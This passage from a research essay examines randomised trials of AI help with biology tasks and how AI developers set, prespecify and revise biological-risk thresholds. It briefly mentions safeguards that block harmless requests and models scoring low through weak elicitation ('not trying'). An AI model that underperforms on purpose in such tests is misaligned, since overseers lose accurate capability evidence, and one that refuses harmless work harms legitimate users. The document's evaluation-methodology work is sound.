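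The study covered only 21 manuscripts and had no comparison group, so it shows only that the method is workable. Ordinary reviewers might have caught some of the same problems. The team met no opposition to a proper trial from authors, editors or reviewers, and such a trial would be a much fairer test of checking than a data sheet was.

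## Randomised trials of AI help with biology tasks

Researchers have run only a few randomised trials of whether AI models help people with biology that could be misused. OpenAI ran one of the earliest, and its report mentions no preregistration. Critics disputed whether the trial had found an effect.

### OpenAI's 2024 study and its correction

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and half to use GPT-4 as well. The biologists assigned to GPT-4 had a special version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. All participants wrote answers to five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Graders who didn't know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10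 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how hard participants found it.

With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students. OpenAI ran 50 tests, one for each of the five measures on each of the five tasks in each group. None of the differences was significant after a Bonferroni correction. If the correction covered all 50 tests, each needed a p-value below 0.001. With 25 people on each side, a single test at the usual 5% threshold has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. At a 0.1% threshold, the difference must be about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large, to have the same chance of being detected.

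According to a footnote, the difference would have been significant if OpenAI had looked only at total accuracy, because it would not have needed to correct for multiple comparisons. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that this was the right analysis, because whether the model made people more accurate was the obvious question from the start. He thought OpenAI had understated the risk, though probably not on purpose. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) also suggested that OpenAI's conclusion, "at most a mild uplift", might overstate its results.

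Marcus has a good case that accuracy was the natural primary outcome. But completeness was also a reasonable choice, as was the number of people scoring at least 8 out of 10, the threshold OpenAI used for concern after considering others. People can easily call a measure obvious once they know it gives a significant result. If OpenAI had registered one sentence beforehand naming total accuracy as the primary outcome, it could have tested that outcome without a correction for multiple comparisons, and there would have been little to dispute.

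OpenAI disclosed the awkward result, though only in a footnote. It also acknowledged that standard methods guard mainly against false positives, as Vaccaro and colleagues later did.

### Active Site's trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger trial that had a public plan. Active Site, a research nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a working laboratory between June and August 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Random assignment gave 76 participants only the internet and 77 both the internet and leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the models' safety filters switched off.

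The participants attempted five tasks with low-risk materials and almost no instructions. Three of these, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, formed the core of the trial because someone building a dangerous virus from its genetic sequence would need similar skills. Before participants started, the team registered a plan that defined the primary outcome as the share of people who completed all three. The team registered its statistical analysis plan after the trial had begun but before unblinding, as medical trials often do.

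Participants knew which group they were in, so the team focused on hiding the assignments from everyone else. Participants handed in samples under secret codes, and two coordinators who took no part in the assessment collected the samples and mixed the two groups' together. An independent statistician assigned participants to groups using random numbers that a US government service publishes at fixed times. The team had preregistered which times it would use, so nobody could repeat the draw until it produced the groups they wanted.

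### Five possible headlines

| Possible headline | With AI | Without AI | Result | Place in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doesn't help novices complete the core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | P = 0.759 | Primary outcome |
| AI may help novices grow cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.059 | Secondary outcome, all participants |
| AI significantly improves cell culture | 79.7% | 62.5% | P = 0.025 | Supporting analysis, regular attenders only |
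| AI users grow cells six days sooner | 33 days | 39 days | P = 0.02 | Exploratory outcome |
| AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | Post hoc |

All five results are in the paper, but the plan makes the first one the trial's main result. Without a plan, a team could have led with any of them. Someone who wanted to alarm readers would choose the third, and someone who wanted to reassure them would point out that people with AI did slightly worse on the core tasks.

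The third headline depends on leaving out 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. Active Site removed 13 people from the AI group and 12 from the other, and a committee that didn't know which group each person was in made the decisions. The knee-pill company in the invented trial removed patients only from the group taking the pill. The percentages imply that only two of the excluded people in each of Active Site's groups had succeeded at growing cells, so removing them widened the gap from 14 to 17 points mainly because most of them had failed in both groups. This exclusion is much less suspect than the knee-pill company's, but like any per-protocol analysis it could still be biased.

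The trial also set a fairly low statistical bar for finding uplift. The preregistration specified a one-sided test at the 5% level, twice the 2.5% usual in drug trials, and the team didn't correct for having four secondary outcomes. These choices would be weaknesses in a drug trial, but they make more sense in a safety test.

The fifth headline result is a pooled estimate from a model that Hong and colleagues built because so few people had completed the core tasks. The model combines all five tasks and estimates that AI makes success at a "typical" task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. That range runs from a modest hindrance to a large benefit. Pooling is a sensible way to use more of the data, since the primary outcome rests on nine successes (four with AI and five without). But it assumes that success at one task is informative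 about the others, and the team chose it after seeing the results, labelling it post hoc throughout.

They are less careful in one part of their discussion, where they write that access to AI "did improve cell culture performance" by reducing the time and attempts needed. The exploratory result on speed supports this, but the difference in success rate among all participants, an outcome ranked higher in the plan, was not significant.

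The team's public summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, also gives the primary outcome first. It then reports "a positive trend", with the AI group ahead on 16 of 17 steps, while the paper has it ahead on 21 of 22. Both counts make the evidence look stronger than it is, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. A group that gets ahead at the start will tend to stay ahead, and many of the 21 leads come from the same people.

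The count also depends on how the steps are defined. Ten people in each group reached the preregistered milestone for partial success in producing the virus, which was 13.0% of the AI group and 13.2% of the other group. The step-by-step analysis uses a lower cut-off at that point, which puts the AI group ahead instead of very slightly behind.

### What the primary outcome can rule out

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in completing the core tasks runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. The trial is therefore good evidence against a gain anywhere near the 21.6 points the team had planned for, from 18.8% success without AI to 40.4% with it. The p-value of 0.759 doesn't show that AI gave no help, because the interval includes smaller gains.

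The trial is much weaker evidence against smaller gains. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had only a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

Whether a possible gain of 6.9 points is reassuring depends on how much uplift would be dangerous. The team designed the trial to detect uplift, not to show that any uplift was small, and it did not say in advance how much it would tolerate. The result would have fallen within a limit of 10 points, while a limit of 5 would have left the question open. Anyone who sets a limit now does so already knowing whether the result falls within it.

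### Changes to the plan

According to the paper, the team changed several things after preregistering. In the most interesting change, which looks purely technical, the statistical analysis plan (SAP) replaced the preregistered z-test with Fisher's exact test. The z-test is a standard way of comparing two percentages, but it relies on an approximation that is poor when successes are rare.

This was the right choice for the primary outcome. But the SAP also used Fisher's test for the individual tasks, and 95 people succeeded at growing cells, which is plenty for a z-test. In its simplest form the z-test gives a p-value of about 0.042 for that task among all participants, below the 5% threshold, compared with 0.059 from Fisher's test. (A common variant of the z-test, with a "continuity correction", brings it back to about 0.059.)

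So a defensible choice of test decided whether the trial's strongest secondary result was significant. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, so a reader might suspect that the team chose the test to favour a particular conclusion. The team could not have dispelled that suspicion if it had changed the test after unblinding. But it registered the new test before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI, so the analysts could not yet have known which conclusion each test would favour.

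The other important change affected the primary outcome directly. After the trial ended but before unblinding, the team cut the amount of virus that participants had to produce to a fifth of the original requirement. Hong and colleagues explain that participants had received too little material to meet the original requirement, and that the team based the new one on what its own staff could achieve. The explanation is reasonable, and the lower requirement applies to both groups equally.

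The change to the standard for success probably mattered, though. Fourteen people in the AI group met the new standard, while only ten reached the milestone meant to mark partial progress, which was possible because the two used different measurements. The paper gives success rates only under the new standard. Reporting success rates under the original standard as well would have shown readers how much the change affected the result, and would have taken the team very little work.

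The remaining changes are small. On the second day the team relaxed the score that participants needed on a warm-up task before moving on, and it later added two analyses of how heavily people used AI and YouTube. Hong and colleagues declare all of these changes. The paper also gives two versions of the pass mark for growing cells. In the introduction, more than 85% of the cells must be alive at each of three stages, but in the methods section the threshold for the first stage is 70%. This looks like loose wording in the introduction, and readers can check it because the team has published its preregistration appendix, SAP and analysis code.

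### Predictions made before the results

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result in advance, which made it harder to dismiss a null result as something everyone expected. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

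| Success at all three core tasks | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters expected AI to help a lot. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, though with only 17 of them the comparison is noisy. Judged by the forecasts, the trial was also somewhat small. By the usual formula, it would have needed about 115 people in each group to have the intended 90% power to detect a true difference between 12% and 27%.

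The survey also asked forecasters to estimate the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. Three months later, Parry and colleagues told them the trial's results, and 65 of them answered again. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, with 26 lowering their estimates, 30 leaving them unchanged and nine raising them. If a repeat of the trial in 2026 found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, the median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7%.

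Such an answer is close to a decision rule. It records how worried people would be by a given result before anyone has a reason to explain the result away, though it doesn't specify which result should trigger stronger safeguards. It also helps that the forecasters weren't selling a model.

### The case against significance tests

Some researchers who run these studies don't think they should be run like drug trials. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees without laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to make a harmless protein, a common procedure that takes about three days. Five used the internet, and the other five used both the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. Staff gave some help to people who got stuck.

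There are three ways to count the successes:

- On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the procedure, compared with one of the five without.
- Including second attempts, it was four against three.
- Counting only people whose final sample turned out to contain the protein, it was three against two.

The methods section treats detection of the protein as success, which suggests the third count, but the results section summarises the outcome as 80% against 60%, which is the second count. None of the three counts shows a difference close to statistical significance. With groups this small, even four successes against one would give a one-sided p-value of about 0.10.

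Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They add that regulators and designers do not currently need one unambiguous answer from such a study. They would rather have a detailed record of where people go wrong and what role the AI played. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Observations like this, rather than a p-value, led them to suggest that developers might hinder misuse by having models refuse to give instructions for operating specific laboratory equipment.

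In Active Site's trial, chat logs showed that the models often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA, which helps to explain why AI didn't raise the success rate on that task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The argument against testing is weaker. Differences between people are the reason to randomise them, and they call for larger groups rather than abandoning the comparison. A developer deciding whether to release a model with weaker safeguards does face something close to a yes-or-no question. A detailed record with no analysis plan leaves researchers even freer to choose what to emphasise than a table of outcomes does. The Los Alamos pilot had ten participants and produced three versions of its main result.

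*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for such trials, agrees with part of the Los Alamos position. It recommends moving away from simply judging results significant or not, and towards estimating effect sizes with confidence intervals. But it keeps formal statistics, and lists small samples and analyses that were not prespecified among the main threats to a trial's conclusions. It also sets a strict significance threshold of 0.005 for novel claims that AI caused an effect.

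A threshold of 0.005 suits a researcher announcing a discovery, but it could do harm in a safety test, because a study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual threshold of 0.05 has only about a 50% chance at 0.005. Combining the stricter threshold with the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues want would take far more participants.

### Models that change faster than trials

Four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial, and the team gave the AI group two of them partway through. The trial therefore measured the effect of access to the models current that summer rather than to any one model. A member of the team, writing for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, says that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. He proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year to check whether the quicker tests that developers use for each release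 are still being interpreted correctly. He also warns that trials may underestimate the danger because participants can be slow to learn to use the models well. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to examine.

The forecasters had expected 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat of the trial, but they had been badly wrong about the first one. As of October 2026, no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models was publicly known, so their new forecast could not yet be checked.

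*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a newer study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, tested novices on computer-based biology problems. It compared people using AI models with people using only the internet, across several models and problem sets. Its abstract mentions no preregistration. A study with that many possible comparisons needs a dated plan at least as much as Active Site's did, and without one readers can't tell which comparison was meant to be the main one. Computer tasks also can't show whether novices could do the work by hand, which is where most of Active Site's participants failed.

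## Biological-risk thresholds in AI developers' documents

Even after a well-run uplift trial, the developer usually decides whether the measured help is dangerous, using capability thresholds it wrote itself. Such a threshold can serve the same purpose as a prespecified primary outcome only if the developer fixes it before testing and words it precisely enough for readers to tell whether a result has crossed it.

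### How developers word their thresholds

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve companies that had published policies on severe AI risks. Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds. Most described their thresholds in words, but xAI and Magic relied heavily on scores from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Microsoft said it preferred qualitative thresholds because they were more flexible while the science was at an early stage.

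The biology thresholds of three leading developers are all verbal.

| | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | CB-2: can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon |
| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without human help |
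| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift level 1: helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None published |

None of the three attaches a number to "significantly", "meaningful" or "severe". OpenAI does specify a comparison, with the tools available in 2021. This is useful because if a developer compared each model only with the one before, eight releases that each raised novices' success by 10% would together more than double it (1.1^8 ≈ 2.1), and no single release would look alarming. But an uplift trial run today compares the model with today's internet, which in drug-trial terms makes it a different estimand, and the developer has to explain how the trial's result bears on the comparison with 2021.

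Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to turn the companies' wording into numbers that an outsider could audit, but concluded that the evidence for biology was too thin. They multiply the chances of success at six successive stages of an attack. A novice with a 50% chance at each stage would have an overall chance of 0.5^6, or about 1.6%. An AI model that made one stage certain would only double that, while one that raised every stage to 70% would take it to about 12%. A high score on a test of one stage is therefore weak evidence about the overall risk, and most existing tests cover the early stages, where the main obstacle is information. There are also almost no real attacks to check the estimates against.

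So developers have a good reason not to state their thresholds as a probability of catastrophe, but they could still state which results on their own tests would change their minds.

### STREAM and criterion 6(ii)

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for what model reports should disclose about chemical and biological tests, much as CONSORT does for trial articles. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks and offers only preliminary guidance on uplift trials. The standard grades only the reporting, so a developer could score well by fully describing a poor test.

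Most of the criteria concern details such as the number of questions, the version of the model, and whether its safeguards were switched on. Criterion 6(ii) comes closest to preregistration. To meet the minimum, a developer must state what results, or other evidence, could have significantly changed its conclusion about the model. For full credit it must also state whether it preregistered those conditions, either publicly or with a credible third party. (Read literally, an honest "no" would seem to earn full credit, which can hardly be the intention.)

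The minimum alone is weak protection, because a developer can meet it with conditions written after testing. McCaslin and colleagues cite preventing "goal-post shifting" as a reason for preregistration. Like CONSORT, their standard lets people change their minds later if they acknowledge it.

They illustrate the criterion with an invented model. Its developer sends its conditions to two government testing bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), before running the tests. The model moves to a higher risk tier if it meets at least three of these five conditions:

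- It beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
- It raises novices' success by at least 30 percentage points.
- Testers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time.
- Internal tests find a "major" increase in threat in at least four scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks it needs stronger safeguards.

Two of the five conditions rest on people's judgement, so a developer can preregister without reducing everything to a score. But a precise rule can still be lax. A model that beat the experts on every benchmark and raised novices' success by 60 points would meet only two of the conditions. A rise from 5% to 25%, which worried the forecasters who followed Active Site's trial, wouldn't even meet the second condition. The example shows the format and doesn't propose actual limits, but it suggests that whoever receives the conditions should comment on them as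 well as store them.

Developers may leave sensitive details out of the public report if they show those details to an independent third party, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them.

### Three model reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti's *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. Two of the researchers graded most of the benchmarks separately, and then all three met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. They sent their grades to the companies for comment before finalising them. All three had helped to write STREAM, so they knew its criteria well but weren't neutral about whether those criteria were the right ones.

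At least one of the three reports fully or partly satisfied each of 16 of the 23 criteria in the summary. No report even partly satisfied the other seven, which included criterion 6(ii), because no developer had given concrete conditions that would have overturned its own conclusion.

Anthropic came fairly close to a prespecified analysis plan by publishing a threshold for each benchmark, but it didn't explain how it would combine the results. Five tests can produce 32 patterns of results above and below their thresholds, and separate thresholds clearly settle only two, all above and all below. OpenAI's policy mentions "indicative thresholds" that the company uses internally. OpenAI may therefore have had a decision rule before it tested o3, just as a drug company may have an unpublished statistical analysis plan, but readers of the report couldn't check.

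The comparison also found a case in which the form of a test changed whether a new model appeared to improve on an earlier one. OpenAI gave o3 a virology benchmark as multiple-choice questions with one answer each, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier model o1. SecureBio, which created the benchmark, recommends a harder version in which the model has to select every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report came out, so this isn't evidence that OpenAI chose the more flattering version, but a developer that had both results could choose which one to report.

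The choice of comparison mattered in Google DeepMind's report, which set Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores beside those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the rest. (On the virology test the experts had taken the harder version, so that comparison flatters the model.)

The finding on criterion 6(ii) rests on three reports that all came out before STREAM existed, so it isn't a compliance rate. The sample also favoured the industry, because Reed and colleagues chose some of the most detailed reports of the time. They thought reporting was becoming more detailed and recommended repeating the exercise on later models.

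They also accept that developers may be justified in weighing the evidence as a whole, which is harder to preregister than a score. They suggest that a developer publish an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk than it expects, without committing to act on them.

### Four decisions

The questions that auditors ask about a drug trial's plan also work for developers' decisions about biological risk.

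| Decision | Was the rule dated before the result? | Number or judgement? | Who held it? | Was a change declared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic gives Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards, May 2025 | Yes | Judgement, with numbers for single tests | Anthropic, in a public policy | Threshold unchanged; a change to the safeguards declared |
| OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High, July 2025 | Yes | Judgement, with internal indicative thresholds | OpenAI, in a public policy | Threshold unchanged |
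| Anthropic rewrites its policy, February 2026 | Not tied to one result | Judgement | Anthropic, in a public policy | Yes, with reasons |
| Anthropic finds Mythos 5 below CB-2, June 2026 | Published two weeks before the finding, but perhaps not before the first results | Judgement | Anthropic, in a public policy | Yes, and signalled in April |

In all four cases the threshold was public, so anyone could have kept a dated copy. But the public didn't have a decision rule connecting the test results to the threshold.

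### Precautionary classification in 2025

Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In 2025 Anthropic tied them to AI Safety Levels, numbered sets of protections against misuse and theft of the model. When it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic explained that it had to apply the stronger set, ASL-3, if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below one. It applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 for the second reason, without having determined that the model needed it. Anthropic later said that improving test results meant it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training.

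One of those results came from an uplift trial. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025), quoting the model's system card, reports that people using Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored 2.53 times as high as those of people with only the internet. The trial tested written plans, whereas Active Site's volunteers had to do laboratory work. McCaslin and colleagues cite the trial as an example of a valuable kind of test, but say such tests may have limited value if outsiders can't scrutinise the method.

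The ratio of 2.53 is hard to interpret without the underlying scores. If the internet group averaged 10 out of 100, the AI group averaged about 25, a gain of 15 points. If the internet group averaged 30, the AI group averaged about 76, a gain of 46. Under a rule that set the limit at a gain of 30 points, the first result would pass and the second would fail, though the ratio is the same. A decision rule therefore has to specify the metric as well as the limit, as a registry entry for a drug trial does. The the phrase "sufficiently far below" is also too vague to determine whether 2.53 is close to the threshold. Anthropic decided that it was too close, but a less cautious company could have applied the same wording and reached the opposite conclusion.

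Anthropic had also amended the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May, eight days before it released Opus 4. The amended standard no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic disclosed the change, although the timing could look like weakening a standard just before having to meet it. It explained that its weapons scenarios involved large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, and that theft by an employee was a less likely route to that. The amendment did not change the biology threshold.

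OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology, and it did the same with GPT-5 soon afterwards. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI said it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met the High threshold and was acting as a precaution. It had written that threshold in April. It had already warned that versions of an earlier system, deep research, without safeguards were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known threats.

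Outcome switching favors the company, since promoting a secondary outcome makes its drug look better than it is. In contrast, a developer that classifies a model as dangerous without being sure takes on extra safeguards that it may not have needed. If either developer departed from its rule, it did so against its own short-term interest.

Under a precautionary rule, a developer adds safeguards unless a trial rules danger out, so an inconclusive result from a small, noisy trial leads to more safeguards. This gives the developer a reason to pay for a larger trial. A developer that adds safeguards only when a trial proves danger can ignore the same inconclusive result.

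Caution can inconvenience legitimate scientists, since Anthropic has admitted that its biology safeguards sometimes block harmless requests. But it may have been less of a burden on the company than it looks. Anthropic explains in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had begun to implement the protections in anticipation of future models, so much of the work was presumably done by May. A precautionary classification also doesn't establish what a model can do, and the public still doesn't know whether Opus 4 or GPT-5 could have given a novice dangerous help. Active Site's trial, which used models from the same summer, found no gain on its core tasks but couldn't exclude a small one.

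### Anthropic's move away from prespecified tests

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company stopped using prespecified evaluations in October 2024 to decide whether a model had reached a threshold. It has since required an affirmative case that the model is far enough from the threshold. Anthropic's reasons were that predefined tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the real threshold, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for advance board approval to be practical.

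Anthropic (2026) disclosed in its policy's change log that its latest round of testing had replaced the tasks the policy specified for measuring a model's autonomy with ones it believed were a better test. It also disclosed that it had finished the round three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged that none of this posed more than minimal risk. Replacing the tasks would count as a declared change of outcome in a drug trial. Readers could weigh Anthropic's explanation for the change only because the earlier policy had named the tasks.

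Anthropic was right that a test written into a long-lived policy goes out of date. The ANCHOR trial of Vascepa showed that an agreed measure can lose its meaning even over the few years of one trial. Medicine deals with this by giving each trial its own analysis plan, shortly before the data are ready. A developer could likewise choose its best current tests for each model and, a week before running them, write down what the results would mean, and Anthropic's reasons don't count against doing this.

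Anthropic published the larger rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, on 24 February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the first version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research.

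Anthropic now states that it can't give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, which directly limits prespecification. Instead, it publishes a risk report every three to six months with its evidence and reasoning. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, make the final judgement and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

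Under the new system, Anthropic must obtain an external review of a report that is heavily redacted and covers a model that has passed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Passing only a biology threshold doesn't trigger this requirement, though the Trust can ask for a review of any report.

Anthropic publishes each new version of its policy on or before the date it takes effect, lists the differences and keeps the old versions online back to 2023, somewhat as ClinicalTrials.gov does with registry entries. A reader who compares two versions can see how the threshold changed but may still not know which test results would have crossed it in either version.

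### Mythos 5 and the revised threshold

The upper biology threshold changed shortly before a model came close to it. In April 2026, the policy defined CB-2 as the ability to "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts, make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. In that month's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, quoted by Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged that if this wording was taken at face value, "many models already" gave significant help to people working on new weapons. Anthropic called this a very literal reading that missed the risk the policy was about, and said it would probably revise the text.

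It did so on 26 May. To cross CB-2, a model must now be able to stand in for the human experts whose scarcity is the main barrier to developing new weapons. A well-resourced team could then complete the whole project with the model instead of having to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

The system card for Mythos 5 came two weeks later. Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it didn't cross CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that without its safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

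That last phrase is very close to the old definition of CB-2. The old threshold also required the potential for damage far beyond COVID-19, so the finding doesn't prove that Mythos 5 would have crossed it. But the new wording made "not crossed" much easier to defend. The revision raised the bar for how much the model has to contribute but lowered the bar for potential damage, which now need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

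ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a page from a site that tracks companies' terms, reports that Anthropic characterises its rewording of the CB-2 threshold as a clarification. In one sense it was, since Anthropic had already declined to apply the old wording literally. But for an outside reader, the old wording was the rule. Even if Anthropic's intention stayed the same, that rule has changed if many models met the old wording in April and fewer meet the new wording in June.

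The timing of Anthropic's revision looks worse than the reasoning. Anthropic announced in April that a revision was likely, for a reason that came from models already out. That reason would have been just as good if Mythos 5 had never existed, and the FDA's decision to abandon triglycerides as a measure passed the same test. But unlike the FDA, which wasn't selling the drug, Anthropic revised a threshold for its own products. It also may have had early results for Mythos 5 by 26 May, whereas the dates of ANCHOR's results were known. A dated record of when testing began, held by someone outside Anthropic, would settle whether it did.

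The threshold may have mattered less in practice than its wording suggests. Crossing CB-2 would commit Anthropic to protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses, and to giving governments policy recommendations on the most worrying threats. Anthropic found that the threshold had not been crossed, but still acted with some caution. When it released the companion model Fable 5, it wrote that the biology abilities of this class of model posed a substantial risk of uplift to malicious actors, and that it had deliberately made the safeguards stricter than would be ideal.

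Anthropic handled uncertainty differently in 2025 and 2026. In 2025 it couldn't show that Opus 4 was far enough below the lower threshold, so it treated the threshold as crossed. In 2026 it was unsure about the upper threshold and treated it as not crossed. The policy had changed in between. Anthropic's risk reports now have to discuss whether the company believes it has crossed a threshold, which is a different question from whether it has shown that it hasn't. The change may be justified, since far fewer people could exploit expert-level help than help for novices. But "not crossed" in 2026 doesn't necessarily mean what "sufficiently far below" meant in 2025.

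The finding for the next model, Mythos 5.1, is easier to audit. In September Anthropic again judged that the model had CB-1 capabilities and fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards for the public version. The definition had by then been public for more than three months, so nobody could suspect Anthropic of writing it to fit that model's results.

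## Lodging AI-bio protocols and thresholds with a regulator

If a developer sent a dated copy of its test plan to someone outside the company, readers would have less reason to wonder when it set its thresholds. Vaccaro and colleagues want government AI institutes, such as the UK's AISI and the American institute now called CAISI, to run a "secure preregistration track". Researchers would lodge their plans in a repository with restricted access, and independent experts would review the methods before anyone collected data. Approved auditors could check the work later, and attackers wouldn't see the protocol early.

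The proposal is one short paragraph in their paper. It combines the dated record of a trial registry with the early review of an FDA special protocol assessment, but unlike a registry, it wouldn't make the plan public. It doesn't cover how anyone would record amendments or who would compare the plan with the final report.

Related proposals would have companies file even earlier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies notify the government before a large training run. They might eventually also have to argue that the run is acceptably safe and include their testing plans. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would have high-risk organisations preregister their research plans with a verification authority. This is meant to prevent restricted research, but it would leave a similar dated record.

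### What a filing would contain

A workable filing has to close the loopholes that auditors found in drug trials, along with a few that are peculiar to AI models.

| Part of the filing | What the developer would state | What it would make harder |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, and which safeguards are switched off | Testing a weaker version than the one on sale |
| Elicitation (drawing out the model's full ability) | Prompts, tools, attempts per question, computing limits | Getting a low score by not trying |
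| Tests | Primary outcome, comparison group, sample size | Promoting whichever test was reassuring |
| Exclusions | How to treat dropouts, refusals and failed runs | Dropping awkward results |
| Decision rule | Which results cross the threshold, which clear the model, and what follows if neither happens | Moving the limit |
| Earlier runs | Every pilot and earlier test of the model | Filing a plan to fit a known result |

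Elicitation has no close equivalent in a drug trial. McCaslin and colleagues show why it matters with a hypothetical model that averages 47.3% on a benchmark under standard conditions. With extra tools, longer time limits and the best of five attempts, the same model scores 63.7%. If the decision rule set the limit at 55%, the developer could determine whether the model exceeded it by choosing how much elicitation to use.

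The institute would timestamp the filing before the developer began the main tests. The developer could still amend it, but each amendment would go into a log with its date, the reason and the results the staff had seen by then. After the tests, someone independent of the developer would compare the model report with the filing, as the *COMPare* team did with trial articles, and the institute would publish a short summary of the findings.

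### One trial, two verdicts

Suppose that a developer had relied on Active Site's laboratory trial to decide whether its models had crossed a biology threshold. It could have used either of these rules:

- **Rule A** counts the threshold as crossed only if significantly more people complete the core tasks with AI than without it.
- **Rule B** clears the model only if the trial rules out a doubling of the success rate.

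The trial found no significant difference in its primary outcome (four successes with AI, five without), so under Rule A the model has not crossed the threshold. Hong and colleagues estimated a risk ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it) of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval includes 2, so under Rule B the model has not been cleared.

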